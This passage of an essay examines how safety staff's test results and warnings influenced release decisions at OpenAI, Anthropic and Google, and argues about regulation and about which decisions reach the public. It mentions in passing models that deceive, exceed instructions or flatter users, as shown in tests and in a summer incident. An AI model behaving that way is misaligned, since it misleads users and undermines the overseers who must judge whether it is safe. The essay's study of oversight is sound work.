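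Public pressure and the test results could both have contributed to the cancellation. In August, before the cancellation, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. The Hugging Face incident may have persuaded the company to raise its standard, and the tests may then have shown that GPT-6.1 failed to meet it. The incident was also evidence of what badly behaved agents can do, so greater caution afterward was not necessarily a response to bad publicity.

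It would help to know whether the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released before the summer's incidents became public. If it did, OpenAI had changed its release standard. A dated record of that standard would show whether OpenAI set it before or after seeing the results.

### Decisions at Anthropic and Google

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, according to the model's system card. The model had done too well on the automated tests for them to rule this out. In the final count, none of the employees thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Under the safety policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

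Some of the 16 had first given answers that pointed the other way. When Anthropic contacted them, they explained that they had been thinking of an easier standard or had changed their minds. Checking surprising answers was reasonable, but if the company checked only those that would have triggered stricter safeguards, it could have missed mistakes in the others. Asking a few of those who had said no to explain their answers too would have been fairer. Whoever runs the survey chooses whom to question again, and the two people who decided might not have noticed such a small choice.

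In April 2026, Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work and, as Veja notes, released a related model with more restrictions in June. Anthropic said in the system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. Somebody must therefore have proposed and approved a stricter limit than the policy required, but the company announced it as a collective decision.

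In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February 2026, Google put the model at a warning level for cybersecurity but below the critical level. At the critical level, a governance body would have had to approve the safety case. The people who interpreted the tests therefore influenced both who had to agree to the release and what those decision-makers would think of the model.

### Where staff changed the outcome

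The table compares the better-documented cases. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened without the staff's evidence or warnings.

| Decision | Main kind of evidence | What would happen if nobody intervened | Probable outcome without the staff's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Sworn testimony | He would stay | He stays, at least for a time |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Anonymous reports and OpenAI's reply | Launch on the planned date | The same |
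| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's own review | Release | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own documents | Non-compliant work stays paused | An earlier release with weaker safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | An interview and statements by OpenAI | Launch in October | Release in October |

Staff seem to have changed the outcome for both Astra models, but they may not have steered anyone. OpenAI's leaders had just dealt with a serious incident and had publicly committed to stricter standards, so they might well have made the same choices after reading every test result. Altman's dismissal is the most likely case of steering, because the directors heard only one side and the person who prepared the memo deliberately kept it from the other side.

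The staff who warned about the GPT-4o update had the least influence, although they were right. They opposed a release that was already under way, and they had no figures, while other staff had figures that favored launching. By the time of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had tests for deception and for exceeding instructions, so the people who wanted to stop the release could show results. The company's attitude had also changed after a frightening summer, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of that change from the effect of better evidence.

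### Whether companies should decide alone

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such a decision. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and when OpenAI announced the cancellation, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A rival that is behind has even more reason to ignore a warning. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

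If OpenAI holds back a dangerous model while its competitors release equally dangerous ones, the public gains little and OpenAI loses customers. Under a government rule that binds all of them, each company loses less business by being cautious. OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar point after the cancellation, saying that governments should set strong standards for the whole industry, not for one company.

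A regulator with the right to refuse a release would still depend on others for its facts, because the company would have built the model and run most of the tests. The AI Security Institute can do its own testing, which gave the public information about Astra that OpenAI's tests had not, but its report came out after the release. A regulator would need such results beforehand and staff who could interpret them. Those staff would have some of the same influence over the regulator that company staff have over a chief executive.

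A regulator can also have its own aims. An official may fear blame for a disaster more than the less visible harm of keeping a useful model from people who need it, or may want to help a national industry. These are reasons to have more than one body check the evidence, but they don't show that the company, which has the most money at stake, should be the only one to check it. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November can report what they find, but the company still decides on releases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessors' task as evaluating models and safeguards.

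### Decisions nobody hears about

Nearly all these cases became public because something went wrong or a company wanted people to know. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users complained, and Sutskever testified because Musk sued. OpenAI chose to announce its pauses, and it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The public would not hear about an ordinary release in which staff quietly dropped an objection and nothing bad followed.

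The public cases can't show how often executives listen to their safety staff. Suppose executives at a company overrule the staff 20 times, and two of those releases go visibly wrong. They take the staff's advice another 20 times and announce two of those decisions. The public hears of two failures and two acts of caution. It would have heard the same if the executives had taken the advice 200 times and still announced only two of those decisions.

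A mistaken launch is also easier to discover than a mistaken delay. Millions of people tried the flattering version of GPT-4o, and its faults were obvious within days. Nobody outside OpenAI has used GPT-6.1 Astra, so if the tests exaggerated its faults, customers will never find out. A safety team that steered its superiors towards an unnecessary delay would probably get credit for preventing a disaster.

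Better evidence would have to include decisions that nobody chose to publicise. An assessor could pick 20 past release decisions at random from a company's complete list, including those on models it cancelled or delayed, and read the test logs, the draft recommendations and the final decisions. The assessor could also ask the people who ran each set of tests what they had wanted to tell the chief executive, and compare their answers with what the chief executive received.
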